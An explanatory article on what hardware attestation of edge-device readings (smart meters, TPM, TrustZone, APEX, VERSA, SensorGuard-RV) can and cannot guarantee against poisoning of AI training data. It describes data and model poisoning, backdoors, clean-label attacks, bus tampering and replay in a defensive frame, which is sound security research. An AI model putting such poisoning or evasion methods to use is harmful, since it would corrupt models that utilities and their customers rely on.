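# Hardware attestation of AI training data from edge devices: what it can and cannot guarantee against poisoning

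## What does an attestation say about a piece of data?

Hardware attestation lets a device send signed evidence about its hardware and the software it runs, so that someone can check the device remotely. Companies train AI models on data from phones, electricity meters, cameras, vehicles and robots, which are usually called edge devices because they collect data where events happen rather than in a data centre. Some engineers have proposed that these devices attach attestation evidence to every reading, and that whoever trains the model discard readings that arrive without it.

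People hope attestation will keep out poisoned data, which someone has corrupted to make the trained model fail or misbehave. Whether it does depends on what the evidence covers, which is less than the word "attested" suggests.

### From the wire to the forecast

Electricity meters are a good test case, partly because attestation was applied to them early. In *Unified architecture for large-scale attested metering*, LeMay, Gross and colleagues (2007) built a prototype "attested meter" and described it as the first advanced meter to use attestation. In our example, a household meter records consumption every hour, and the utility trains a load-forecasting model on pooled readings from many homes. The model predicts how much electricity customers will use, so that the utility can buy and schedule the right amount of power.

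Between the current in the wire and the forecast there are nine links:

1. The physical quantity, here the electricity the household really uses.
2. The sensing element, the part that responds to the current. It may be a coil around the conductor, a magnetic-field sensor or a small transformer.
3. The wiring that carries the sensing element's signal to the processor.
4. The driver, a small program that fetches the signal as a number.
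5. The processing, which turns raw samples into kilowatt-hours for the hour.
6. The signed record, which leaves the meter.
7. The dataset, where the utility stores the record with millions of others.
8. The label, the answer that the model should learn to give for each example.
9. The trained model.

In load forecasting, the label is a later meter reading, so one bad reading can corrupt the training data twice, as an input and as a label. Other models use labels that come from outside the meter. To train a detector for electricity theft, for example, a utility needs someone to label past customers as honest or not, and the meter's hardware never handles those labels.

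The dataset also includes temperature data, which even a perfect meter would not protect. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes experiments in which Liang and colleagues altered the load data, then the temperature data, then both. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with detectors running.

### What poisoning means

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. It sorts these attacks by what the attacker can control and what the attacker wants.

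Data poisoning corrupts the training examples, for instance by adding false consumption figures to the dataset, while model poisoning corrupts the model itself or the updates that go into it. The difference matters most in federated learning, where devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server that combines them. This suits load forecasting, since customers don't like sharing their consumption data, but a compromised device can send a corrupted update even when its readings are accurate. Attesting the readings doesn't protect against this, so designs such as SLAPP try to extend the evidence from the data to the update.

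The crudest aim of a poisoning attack is general degradation, which means making the model worse overall. *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) reports that an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could shift a household energy forecast by up to 287%. That result came from a linear model on one public dataset, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a utility's forecaster. Damage on that scale also tends to be easy to notice, because the model's ordinary accuracy scores drop. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model goes wrong only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger and spoils the predictions for a few chosen cases, such as one neighbourhood, while barely changing overall accuracy.

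Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A forecasting model that a utility regularly retrains on new meter readings has some of the same weakness, because the public has physical access to the meters.

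### Where the key lives

A hash function turns any record into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the record produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same string. The device uses a private key to create a digital signature of the record's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this record.

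All of that depends on who can access the private key. A device's ordinary software is large and has many vulnerabilities, and malware that takes it over can use any key the software can. The common remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the device's ordinary software.

Arm, whose processor designs are used in most phones and many smaller devices, calls its isolation technology TrustZone. According to *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization* (Mann, 2018), it dates from 2003. TrustZone divides the machine into two worlds. The Normal world runs the operating system and applications, and the Trusted world runs a much smaller set of programs, such as the service that manages keys. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains that, on the company's larger processors, a core works in one world at a time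 and can switch only through code called the secure monitor. Memory is also divided between the worlds. Software in the Trusted world can access both parts, but software in the Normal world cannot access the Trusted world's memory.

The two worlds still need to exchange data, and they do it through shared memory, which malware in the Normal world can write to. Arm therefore warns that the TEE must assume anything arriving from there might be malicious. Suppose the meter's driver runs in the Normal world and passes each reading to a signing service in the Trusted world. If the service makes no further check, it will sign any number that malware leaves in the queue, even though the key is safe and the signing code is unchanged. Designers can avoid this by giving the Trusted world direct control of the sensor. Arm's *System-Wide Security for IoT Devices*, which covers the microcontroller version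 of TrustZone, lists peripherals among the parts that a chip designer can place on the secure side.

An attacker can also distort the training set by suppressing readings, because the Normal world's operating system typically controls when the TEE runs. Malware there cannot forge a signature, but it can stop the meter from signing at hours the attacker chooses, which leaves gaps in the data.

The meter checks the Trusted world's code before running it. When the meter powers up, its first instructions come from read-only memory on the chip, which an attacker cannot rewrite. That code checks the next piece of software before starting it, the next piece checks the one after, and so on up to the TEE and the operating system. The chip's write-once memory can also hold a hash of the manufacturer's public key and a counter that only goes up. The counter stops an attacker from reinstalling an old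 version with a known security hole. The hardware, keys and fixed first code together form the root of trust. No earlier stage can check the root of trust, so people have to trust it, along with the rest of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

### One attestation, step by step

So far only the meter knows that it started properly. Remote attestation is how it convinces the utility:

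1. Challenge. The utility's server sends the meter a nonce, an unpredictable number that it will use only once.
2. Measurement. Protected code in the meter supplies a hash of the software the meter runs. Engineers call this hash a measurement. It has nothing to do with kilowatt-hours; the number from the sensor is the reading.
3. Signature. The protected code puts the measurement and the nonce into one message and signs it with a key that the ordinary software cannot reach.
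4. Comparison. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurement against a list of approved values.
5. Decision. The utility accepts the meter's data or turns it away.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force issued it in January 2023 as an informational document, though people often call it an internet standard. In its terms, the meter is the attester, the party that appraises the evidence is the verifier, and the party that acts on the result is the relying party. A utility that checks its own meters is both verifier and relying party. The manufacturer is usually the endorser, which vouches that this model of meter can protect its key and report its software accurately.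 It usually supplies the approved values too.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a system that passes attestation as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the verifier's owner decides what counts as good. They also point out that physical possession of a device makes further attacks possible, so the owner may prefer to trust only devices on its own premises. A utility can't do that because its meters are in other people's buildings.

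None of the five steps involves a reading. A standard attestation message describes the device. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025), which describes building attestation into a small microcontroller board, lists the typical contents as a device identifier, a security state and the version of the root of trust. To cover a reading as well, the designer has to make the meter add the reading, or its hash, to the message before signing it.

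Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested this kind of binding on a cloud server, using an AI agent's answers instead of readings. The signed message held a hash of the program and a hash of the question and answer together. To test the checks, they changed the program 10 times, the signed message 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Producing the evidence took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5, but a meter's processor is far weaker than a server's. The binding also relies on the approved program having actually computed the output bound to it. Proof of execution, which is evidence that a particular function ran from start to end and produced a particular output, requires a separate mechanism.

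Time causes more trouble than one might expect. A nonce shows that the meter signed recently, but the meter may have taken the reading long before. RFC 9334 gives a test for this. If the verifier sends the nonce at time *s* and appraises the evidence at time *a*, and the meter reports that a delay *d* passed between reading and signing, the reading is recent enough when

(*a* − *s*) + *d* < *T*,

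where *T* is the oldest age the verifier will accept. Say the exchange takes two seconds and the reading waited six hours in storage. With *T* at one hour the verifier rejects it, although the signature is two seconds old at most. The catch is that *d* comes from the meter, and Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock sits outside the protected part. For training a forecaster, an old reading is no problem. A misdated one is, since an hourly reading filed under the wrong hour teaches the model something false.

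### Four claims that people run together

When somebody calls data "attested" or "verified", they could mean any of four things about a record:

1. Integrity: nobody has altered the record since the device signed it.
2. Origin: it came from approved code on a genuine device.
3. Truth: it matches the physical world.
4. Harmlessness: training on it does no harm.

Data can have integrity without coming from a real meter. Anyone with a laptop can generate a key pair, invent a year of consumption figures and sign them, and the signature will be valid. A real meter can also sign false data. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes attackers who take over a smart meter through its communication link and modify the consumption data. If altered software changes a reading before the meter signs it, the record will be wrong even if nobody changes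 it afterwards. Attestation can detect the altered software because its hash won't match the approved values, at least if the alteration was already in place when the meter took the hash.

Data can come from the device it is attributed to and still be wrong, and this has happened on a large scale without any attacker. The University of Twente, in the Netherlands, found electronic meters whose readings were up to 582% above actual consumption. Frank Leferink, a professor there, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters. Interference from ordinary appliances disrupted the meters' sensors, and the size of the error depended heavily on the type of sensor. IBTimes UK reported that one meter with a Rogowski coil (a coil around the conductor) read as much as 276% too high and one with a Hall-effect sensor (which responds to the magnetic field) read 46% too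 low, while a meter with a current transformer stayed within about 10%. NPL (2021), Britain's measurement institute, cites a case in which a switched-on television made a household's recorded consumption fall below zero, as if the set were generating power.

These meters were genuine devices, and EURAMET, the association of Europe's measurement institutes, notes that the error-prone types had passed inspection under EU rules. Even the best attestation hardware in such a meter would produce valid evidence every hour, because the fault is in the sensing element and the evidence starts later in the chain. Jin and colleagues encountered a similar gap in software. They could prove that a safety filter had run on an AI agent's answers, but the filter caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their tests, and they warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

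Accurate data can still be harmful to train on. If every meter reads correctly but most of the homes in the dataset are holiday cottages, or all the readings come from one mild winter, the model will still be badly wrong about a cold January in the city. That is bad sampling, not poisoning, but attackers can also use data that looks legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues describe clean-label attacks, in which the attacker supplies examples but has no control over the labels. They also cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If so, it is hard to see how any check on a single reading could establish whether it is safe to train on.

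The properties on the list also don't build on one another. An old meter with no security can report a true figure, and one false reading among millions may leave the forecast unchanged. Attestation supports integrity and origin, but only to the extent that the trusted computing base is trustworthy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) draws the same distinction for the scoring of grant proposals, where attestation can certify that the approved model processed the unmodified input, but not that the decision was good.

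Vassilev and colleagues include attestation of a dataset's provenance and integrity among the defences against poisoning. But for poisoning that degrades a model's general performance, they describe removing suspicious samples first and then using attestation to protect the rest. A meter that attests its readings reverses this order, signing each one before anyone has checked its quality.

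## How is a reading tied to the code that produced it?

Computer scientists started designing signed sensor readings around 2010, mostly for smartphones. Phones had GPS receivers and decent cameras by then, and companies wanted to build services on their data, but anyone could fake a location or doctor a photograph before uploading it. The early designs relied on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many laptops already contained. A TPM holds signing keys that software cannot copy. Its registers keep a running hash of each piece of software that loads as the machine starts, and the TPM can sign the registers' contents in a message called a quote.

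### The first trusted sensors

*SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a device's TPM should attest the software that collects and processes its sensor data. The proposal was attractive partly because approved software could protect the owner's privacy by making a reading less precise before the owner sent it. The recipient had to trust the TPM and all of the attested software.

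*Trusted sensors* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2014), a Microsoft patent based on a June 2010 application, describes two designs. One uses a hypervisor, software that lets several operating systems share a machine, to keep the user's operating system away from the sensors. An isolated virtual machine reads the sensor and the clock, has the TPM sign both values together, and passes on the result. The recipient has to trust the hypervisor, the code in the isolated virtual machine and the TPM.

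The other design puts a key in each sensor, which signs its own raw readings. Recipients then don't have to trust the software running on the phone, but they still have to trust the sensor's chip and assume that the phone was uncompromised when its owner registered the sensors with the service.

A cheap sensor has no secure clock, so Saroiu and Wolman dated its readings with a TPM counter that only goes up. Say the GPS receiver signs the time 14:00:00 with the counter at 51, the camera signs a photo at 52, and the GPS receiver signs 14:00:40 at 53. The camera must have signed the photo within those 40 seconds.

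Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built working versions for GPS in 2012, one on laptop hardware with a hypervisor and one on an Arm chip with TrustZone (*Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*). They decided against putting keys in the sensors because sensors sell at low margins and the extra logic might raise the price.

Their main addition was to sign the sensor's settings along with the reading. Some GPS receivers have a simulated mode that reports a false location, and a signature on the location alone would not reveal this. For an electricity meter, the comparable setting is the calibration constant that converts the sensor's signal into kilowatt-hours. Recipients had to trust everything on TrustZone's secure side or, on the laptop, the hypervisor and the sensor software. They also had to trust the manufacturer to build the security hardware correctly and keep its signing key secret.

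Liu and colleagues also noticed that a signature on a raw reading no longer verifies once anyone processes the reading, even for a good reason such as cropping a photo. A utility would have the same problem if the meter signed raw samples and then added them up into hourly totals, so the addition would have to be attested too.

### What attesting the software leaves out

Attesting the program that adds up the readings shows only what was in the meter's memory when protected code took the hash. It gives the utility no evidence of what the meter did afterwards.

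*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) lists problems that attestation can miss. The approved program may never run, or it may start and not finish. Malware may change it and restore it before the next attestation. Nothing connects the program to the number that the meter sends, so a meter could hold an intact copy of the approved program, pass attestation every hour, and report figures that some other program made up.

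An earlier system called SMART tried to close the gap by attesting the code and then jumping straight to its first instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that this guarantees only that the code starts. An interrupt or a low-power reset can stop it before it finishes, and the verifier would not find out.

### Putting a hash inside a quote

The simplest way to add a reading's hash to the signed message is to use a field the hardware already provides. A TPM quote has one for caller-supplied data, and Intel's SGX, a TEE for larger processors, has a similar one in its reports. The designer fills this field with a hash of the record and the verifier's nonce, so nobody can attach the quote to a different record.

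Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this in four cases, using a record of an AI agent's action. A genuine record with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov changed the measurement representing the AI model, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched the approved value. An old quote failed against a new nonce, and a forged record failed when paired with a genuine quote. Sokolov emulated the TPM in software, so the experiment tests the logic of the binding but not the strength of any chip.

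The TPM signs any hash it receives without checking the reading behind it. Its registers record only what the machine loaded at startup, so malware that later takes over a running program may be able to get a genuine quote for invented figures. Whether a quote can be trusted therefore depends largely on which programs can request one and whether they are still intact when they do.

Sokolov also points out that when an AI model picks its words partly at random, nobody can check its output by rerunning it. The same limitation applies to meters, because the utility can't measure last Tuesday's electricity consumption again to make up for weak evidence.

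### Proof of execution

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues aimed to get stronger evidence from much less capable hardware. Their design, which they renamed APEX for the 2020 conference version, is for processors such as Texas Instruments' MSP430, which can address about 64 kilobytes of memory and has no TEE. They assume that the attacker may control all of the device's software except what hardware protects.

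The verifier first sends a request that specifies the function to run, where its code is stored in memory and where the output should go, and includes a random challenge. *SLAPP* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes a general form of the protocol in which the verifier authenticates the request so that the device can tell who sent it. The device's ordinary software copies these details into a reserved area of memory and starts the function. It doesn't matter if this software is infected, because a small circuit next to the processor monitors the run.

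The circuit controls a single bit called EXEC, which no software can write. EXEC becomes 1 when the processor reaches the function's first instruction and drops to 0 if anything breaks the rules. It then returns to 1 only if the function starts again from the beginning.

Each rule blocks a particular kind of cheating. The code must stay unchanged from the start of the run until the device has computed the proof, because otherwise malware could run its own program and then copy the approved one over it. The processor must run the function from the first instruction to the last without interruption, because small chips like these have no barriers between programs, and an interrupting program could alter half-finished results. Only the function may write to the output area. If anyone changes the challenge after the run starts, EXEC drops to 0, which stops malware from running the function early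 and attaching the result to a later request.

Once the function has finished, protected code in read-only memory computes the proof:

*H* = HMAC(KDF(*K*, challenge), code, output, metadata).

HMAC is a hash that mixes in a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute or check it. KDF derives a one-time key from the device's master key, *K*, and the challenge. The metadata include the memory addresses, the challenge and EXEC. The verifier has its own copy of the approved code, so it can repeat the calculation with the output it received and EXEC set to 1. If the results match, it accepts.

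The verifier has the same key as the device and could have produced *H* itself. *H* is therefore not a digital signature, and it cannot convince a third party that distrusts the verifier. Later designs, including SLAPP, can use digital signatures.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes put the security definition as two conditions. If the verifier accepts, then:

- the function's code ran completely and without interruption between the verifier sending the request and receiving the response;
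- the output is the direct result of that run.

The original definition is a game in which the attacker controls the device's software and wins by getting the verifier to accept a proof that violates either condition. The scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ negl(*l*),

where *l* is the length of the challenge in bits and negl(*l*) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *l*. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved that anyone who could forge a proof could also break the attestation scheme underneath, and therefore HMAC. They also had software check the circuit's design against the rules, which took about three minutes on a desktop computer. All this assumes that the processor follows its own specification, which they did not verify. They exclude physical attacks too.

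APEX needs little extra hardware. Including the attestation circuit, it adds 44 registers and 302 lookup tables (the basic logic units of a programmable chip), about 6% and 16% more than the bare processor has. The function runs as fast as it would without APEX. Computing the proof takes up to about 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz if the code and output fill all 8 kilobytes of program memory.

The bigger obstacle is that the circuit has to be in the chip. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built their prototype, a fire sensor that reports temperature and humidity, on a programmable chip, but a utility could not add the circuit to installed meters with a software update.

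### One reading, worked through

APEX is poorly suited to measuring hourly consumption directly, because the measuring function would have to run for an hour without interruption. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also point out that plain proofs of execution don't cover results left over from earlier runs, which their stateful version is designed to cover. Alternatively, a separate measuring chip inside the meter could keep a running total, like an odometer. The approved function would then only have to read that total and copy it to the output area, and the utility would subtract the previous total.

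At 18:00 the total was 8,412.30 kWh. At 19:00 the utility sends a new challenge, shortened here to 7F3A, and tells the meter to run the function stored at addresses E000 to E1FF. The function reads 8,413.72 kWh from the measuring chip. EXEC stays at 1, the protected code computes *H*, and the meter sends *H* and the total. The utility repeats the calculation, gets the same *H*, and records 1.42 kWh for the hour.

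The table compares the inputs to the two calculations in this case and five others. The utility always uses the approved code, its latest challenge, EXEC = 1 and whatever total it receives.

| Case | What the meter's *H* covers | Total the utility receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reading | approved code, 8,413.72, 7F3A, EXEC = 1 | 8,413.72 | accepted |
| Total altered on the way to the utility | approved code, 8,413.72, 7F3A, EXEC = 1 | 8,412.72 | rejected |
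| Total altered in the meter after the run | approved code, 8,412.72, 7F3A, EXEC = 0 | 8,412.72 | rejected |
| 18:00 record sent again | approved code, 8,412.30, 21D8, EXEC = 1 | 8,412.30 | rejected |
| Code modified to deduct 1 kWh | modified code, 8,412.72, 7F3A, EXEC = 1 | 8,412.72 | rejected |
| Interference disturbs the sensor | approved code, 8,421.98, 7F3A, EXEC = 1 | 8,421.98 | accepted |

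If someone lowers the total by 1 kWh on its way to the utility, the utility's calculation uses a different output from the meter's, and the results don't match. If malware lowers the total inside the meter before the protected code computes *H*, both calculations use the lower number. The results still don't match, because the write came from outside the function and so EXEC is 0 in the meter's calculation, while the utility's uses 1.

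The replayed record would make it look as though the household used nothing between 18:00 and 19:00. It was valid an hour earlier, but it fails now because the meter computed its *H* with the old challenge, 21D8. The modified program fails because the code is an input to *H*. Restoring the approved code after the run wouldn't help, since any write to the memory that holds the code sets EXEC to 0.

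Suppose interference disturbs the sensor, as it did in the Dutch meters that the University of Twente tested. The worst error in those tests was a reading 582% too high, which would turn the household's 1.42 kWh into 9.68 kWh and bring the total to 8,421.98. The approved function reads that total from the measuring chip and copies it correctly. Every input to the meter's calculation matches the utility's, so the utility accepts the reading and 9.68 kWh goes into the training data.

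De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say their scheme can produce sensors that "cannot lie", which is true if lying means software misreporting what arrived at the processor's input. Liu and colleagues were more careful, saying that their system offers no protection if, for example, someone holds a lighter next to a thermometer.

*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish what a recipient may conclude from an attested value. In its simplest example, a protected program returns the number 42 through untrusted software. The recipient can rely on the number after checking the program's identity, but only because someone has separately proved that this program never attests anything else. A proof about the meter's function could show that its output equals whatever was at the processor's input, but it could not show anything about the current in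 the wire.

### When the approved code has a bug

APEX also relies on the verifier to find any bugs in a function before approving it, which is hard to do. If the function reads messages from outside, an attacker may be able to send one that exploits a bug and makes the processor execute the function's own instructions in an order the programmer never intended. The code in memory is unchanged, and EXEC remains 1 as long as the hijacked run stays inside the approved code and leaves through its last instruction. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) states that APEX by default gives no security against such attacks.

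Control-flow attestation deals with them by recording the route that the processor took through the program. C-FLAT, a system from 2016, keeps a running hash of the route. Each time the program moves to a new block of instructions *n*ᵢ, protected code computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *n*ᵢ),

where H is an ordinary hash function, and the device signs the final value. A hijacked run takes a route that the program doesn't allow and so ends with a hash the verifier doesn't recognise.

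The verifier therefore needs to know which routes are legitimate, and a function with just 20 independent yes-or-no branches has 2²⁰ routes, just over a million. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues consider this an unnecessary burden if the question is only whether the code ran. They also compared the hardware requirements of three control-flow designs. The least demanding would have roughly doubled the MSP430's lookup tables, added about 300% to its registers, and required 150 kilobytes of dedicated memory, more than twice what the processor can address. *Tiny-CFA* avoids the special hardware by having the function write its route into the output area, which the proof of execution already covers.

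Some attacks don't change the route a program takes through its code. For example, a bug might let an attacker overwrite the meter's calibration constant so that it records 60% of real consumption. The program would still go through the same steps, so C-FLAT's hash would be correct. OAT, published in 2020, also checks that each important variable still holds the value the program last wrote there, so it would detect the altered constant when the program next used it.

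DIAT (2019) divides a device's software into modules, attests the ones that handled a particular piece of data, and sends this evidence with the data. This suits a device with a lot of software. For example, a bug in the display doesn't matter to the utility if the display never touches the readings.

If a utility's approved code reads anything an outsider can influence, it probably needs one of these methods in addition to proof of execution. Careful testing may well be enough for a function that only copies a total from one place to another. None of these methods will detect an error if the programmer used the wrong formula, because the program is then doing exactly what its code specifies.

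### Proving what a model computed

Some edge devices send a conclusion instead of a reading. A camera may report a pedestrian, and a meter could report which appliances were running. If a company uses these outputs as labels for training another model, it will want evidence that the right model produced them.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) extended proof of execution to neural networks on cheap devices. The design runs on an existing development board with TrustZone, so it doesn't need a new circuit. Its image-recognition model takes up about 76 kilobytes, too much for the 64 kilobytes of memory on the secure side of the board. Even on a chip with more memory, moving the model to the secure side would add a large neural-network library to the trusted computing base, where a bug could expose the device's keys.

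One design leaves the model and its code in ordinary memory and changes who can access it. When the model is idle, the device's secure side marks that memory as secure, so malware can't read or alter it. To run the model, the secure side switches off interrupts so that nothing else can run, marks the memory as ordinary again and starts the code, which reads the sensor and then runs the network. Afterwards, the secure side makes the memory secure again and signs the result. Because the model's code never runs with the secure side's privileges, a bug in it can't reach the keys, although it can still spoil the result.

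The signature covers the code, the model's identity, a use counter that prevents replay, the settings supplied with the request, and the output. It doesn't cover the camera's image, so a verifier can check the result without seeing the image. People with a meter or a camera at home would probably like this. But a company that never receives the raw data can't inspect it for signs of poisoning.

Kiri and colleagues report a trusted computing base of 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 when everything runs on the secure side. Their protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a run of about 1,161 milliseconds. They exclude signing from that figure because the system they compared it with would also have to sign its results. Signing takes another 230 milliseconds, so a device that currently signs nothing would slow down by about 20%. Setup takes a further 77 milliseconds, normally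 once per session.

They tried to read and overwrite the protected memory, replay a request, exceed the permitted number of runs, and substitute a different model identity. The board blocked every attempt. They ran one test for each type of attack, so the results show that the checks work as intended, but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker. Like the designers of APEX, they exclude physical attacks.

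A more practical limitation is that interrupts stay off for the whole run, which takes over a second. A camera that takes an occasional picture can tolerate this, but a meter whose processor must respond to every pulse from its sensor could miss some and under-record consumption. Kiri and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from another proof-of-execution design, which permits interrupts and includes a hash of the interrupt vector table in the proof.

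In the demonstration with camera images, the images reached the board over a serial line. The approved code both read the line and ran the model, so the proof covers everything from the processor's input onwards, but it contains no evidence that a camera was at the other end of the line.

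## Is the link between the sensor and the protected code secure?

In the worked example, the approved function reads the household's running total from a separate measuring chip. The total crosses the circuit board and passes through a driver and memory before the function can copy it. If someone replaces it on the way, the proof of execution will still be valid, and so would a TEE's signature, because both cover only the value that arrived.

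### Where a reading can change

Most small sensors send their readings over a serial bus, a few wires that carry data one bit at a time. The usual types, I²C and SPI, have no built-in authentication, so the processor uses whatever bytes it receives. Someone with access to the bus can supply a plausible value that even correct firmware will accept, as More, Batista and colleagues (2026) explain in *SentryBus*.

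Whether tampering can be detected depends on where it happens. If a device in the middle of the bus alters the sensor's reply, a monitor on the processor's side may detect an anomaly such as a delay. If the device alters a command on its way to the sensor, traffic on the processor's side looks normal because the processor sent the right command. If malware changes a value in memory, the change leaves no evidence on the bus. A fake sensor that answers at the right address and imitates the original closely enough may leave no digital trace anywhere.

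The same team measured how much a relay on the bus would disturb the traffic. They put one between an optical medical sensor and a processor and had it pass the readings on unchanged. This added a delay of at most 0.842% of the time each reading took, and the schedule and contents of the traffic stayed the same. They have not run any attacks yet, so they claim no detection rate, but a delay that small would probably be hard for a monitor to detect.

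Noori and Shepherd cite published flaws at several points between the sensor and the protected code. In August 2026 Bosch disclosed that a malformed response from a fake or compromised sensor could corrupt measurements in its sensor software. Other researchers found that malicious Android apps could inject sensor events into other apps through a helper service. In a 2025 study of drones, researchers injected bus commands that changed the sensors' operating modes and sampling rates, which disrupted the measurements the flight controller relied on.

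Two of the flaws affected TEEs. A Qualcomm flaw let one trusted application read data from a sensor connection that another had opened, and insecure settings on some NXP chips let ordinary software bypass TrustZone's memory protection. These two are the most worrying here because the most common remedy is to put the sensor behind this kind of protection.

### Reserving the sensor for trusted code

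A processor accesses a peripheral such as a microphone through a range of memory addresses. *Fortress* (Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues, 2023) uses TrustZone to prevent the operating system from reading or writing the microphone's addresses and the memory where its audio is stored. Trusted firmware marks both as secure when the device starts.

Moving the whole microphone driver into the TEE would enlarge the trusted computing base, so Yuhala and colleagues split it. They put the parts that handle sound, about 67% of the code, in the TEE and left the rest outside. On their Nvidia development board, reading the microphone's registers took no longer than before. Copying the data from the trusted driver to a trusted application took about 113 times as long as the equivalent copy in ordinary Linux, and far longer still when they flushed the processor's caches. The delay hardly matters for a sensor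 that sends one number an hour, but it might for continuous audio.

Fortress is designed to protect privacy. It leaves the driver's clock and power management outside the protected code because neither reveals what the microphone hears. But a company collecting training data also needs accurate recordings, and software that controls the clock may be able to distort them by changing the rate at which samples arrive.

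The approach also needs hardware that can reserve memory. The Raspberry Pi 3 supports some TrustZone features but lacks the components to do this, so Fortress could not protect a sensor on it.

De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-from-Birth*, built something comparable for the MSP430, the small processor without a TEE that APEX also used. Their design, VERSA, blocks access to the sensor by default. To allow a reading, the utility sends the device a token for one particular function:

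token = HMAC(KDF(*K*, challenge), code).

The device repeats the calculation on the code in its own memory. If the results match, a small hardware monitor unlocks the sensor for a single run of that function. One of the monitor's rules is

read(sensor) and PC ∉ approved code → reset,

where PC is the address of the instruction that the processor is executing. Any other program that tries to read the sensor therefore restarts the device, and the restart erases whatever was in its working memory. The whole design adds 255 lookup tables and 50 registers to the bare processor. Checking a token takes 100 to 200 milliseconds at 10 MHz.

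Malware that can't read the sensor can still make up a reading. VERSA gives the approved function a one-time key to encrypt its output, but the sample programs used a one-time pad, a cipher that hides a number without stopping anyone from altering it. Noori and Shepherd rate VERSA's integrity protection as only partial. A utility would want to combine VERSA with an authenticated cipher or a proof of execution.

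The third design is for personal computers. In Weiser and Werner's *SGXIO* (2017), a hypervisor gives one trusted driver exclusive use of a device. The driver encrypts the data for an application in an SGX enclave, so the operating system carries only ciphertext. Before relying on this, the enclave uses a TPM quote to check that the hypervisor is genuine. *SGXIO* notes that a compromised computer could pass on a quote from a healthy one, and proposes telling the checking enclave in advance which TPM belongs to its own computer. A utility also has to check which meter a quote came from, because a valid quote from one meter doesn't show that another is healthy.

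They exclude physical attacks, arguing that the person at the keyboard has to be trustworthy anyway. This is reasonable for online banking, where people are protecting their own money, but a customer who can open their electricity meter could benefit from lowering its readings. Fortress and VERSA also exclude physical tampering, so none of the three would detect a relay on the wires between the sensor and the processor.

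### Encrypting every sample

Noori and Shepherd wanted to stop relying on the driver altogether. Their SensorGuard-RV, from November 2026, hands the sensor to a fixed circuit and encrypts each sample before software can touch it. They built it on a programmable chip with an open-source RISC-V processor and an accelerometer, which measures movement. A sample passes through five stages:

1. Setup. Trusted firmware configures the sensor, including its range and sampling rate.
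2. Handover. The firmware sets a write-once switch that connects the sensor to the fixed circuit. Software cannot undo this until the device resets. The switch also cuts off the processor's ordinary SPI hardware, through which software could otherwise have kept reading the raw data.
3. Encryption. At software's request, the circuit reads a sample and encrypts it with Ascon, a cipher that NIST has standardised for small devices. It also computes a tag that nobody can forge without the key.
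4. Transport. Ordinary software copies the encrypted packet through ordinary memory.
5. Release. A new processor instruction decrypts the packet and checks the tag. It writes the sample into a register, the processor's own working storage, only if the check succeeds.

The switch also prevents software from changing the sensor's settings after the handover. This would have blocked the kind of interference in the drone study if the commands came from malware on the device.

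Each packet carries a sequence number *s*, and at the handover the hardware draws a random 96-bit number *E*. The cipher combines them into its nonce,

*N* = *E* ∥ *s*,

where ∥ means that one follows the other. The instruction accepts a packet only if *s* is higher than in the last packet it accepted. Malware can't simply raise *s* on an old packet, because the nonce would change and the tag would no longer match. Packets from before a reset fail as well, since the device has drawn a new *E*.

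This establishes the order of the samples but not their age. Malware can hold back a packet and deliver it late, as long as no newer packet has arrived first. For a load forecaster, this is the misdating problem again. Noori and Shepherd leave a limit on age to future work. The sequence number also counts requests rather than physical measurements, so two valid packets can contain the same measurement.

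A failed check returns zero, but a genuine reading can also be zero, so a program has to check a separate status flag to tell them apart. If a meter's programmer forgot to check the flag, the program would record rejected packets as hours without any consumption.

#### What it costs

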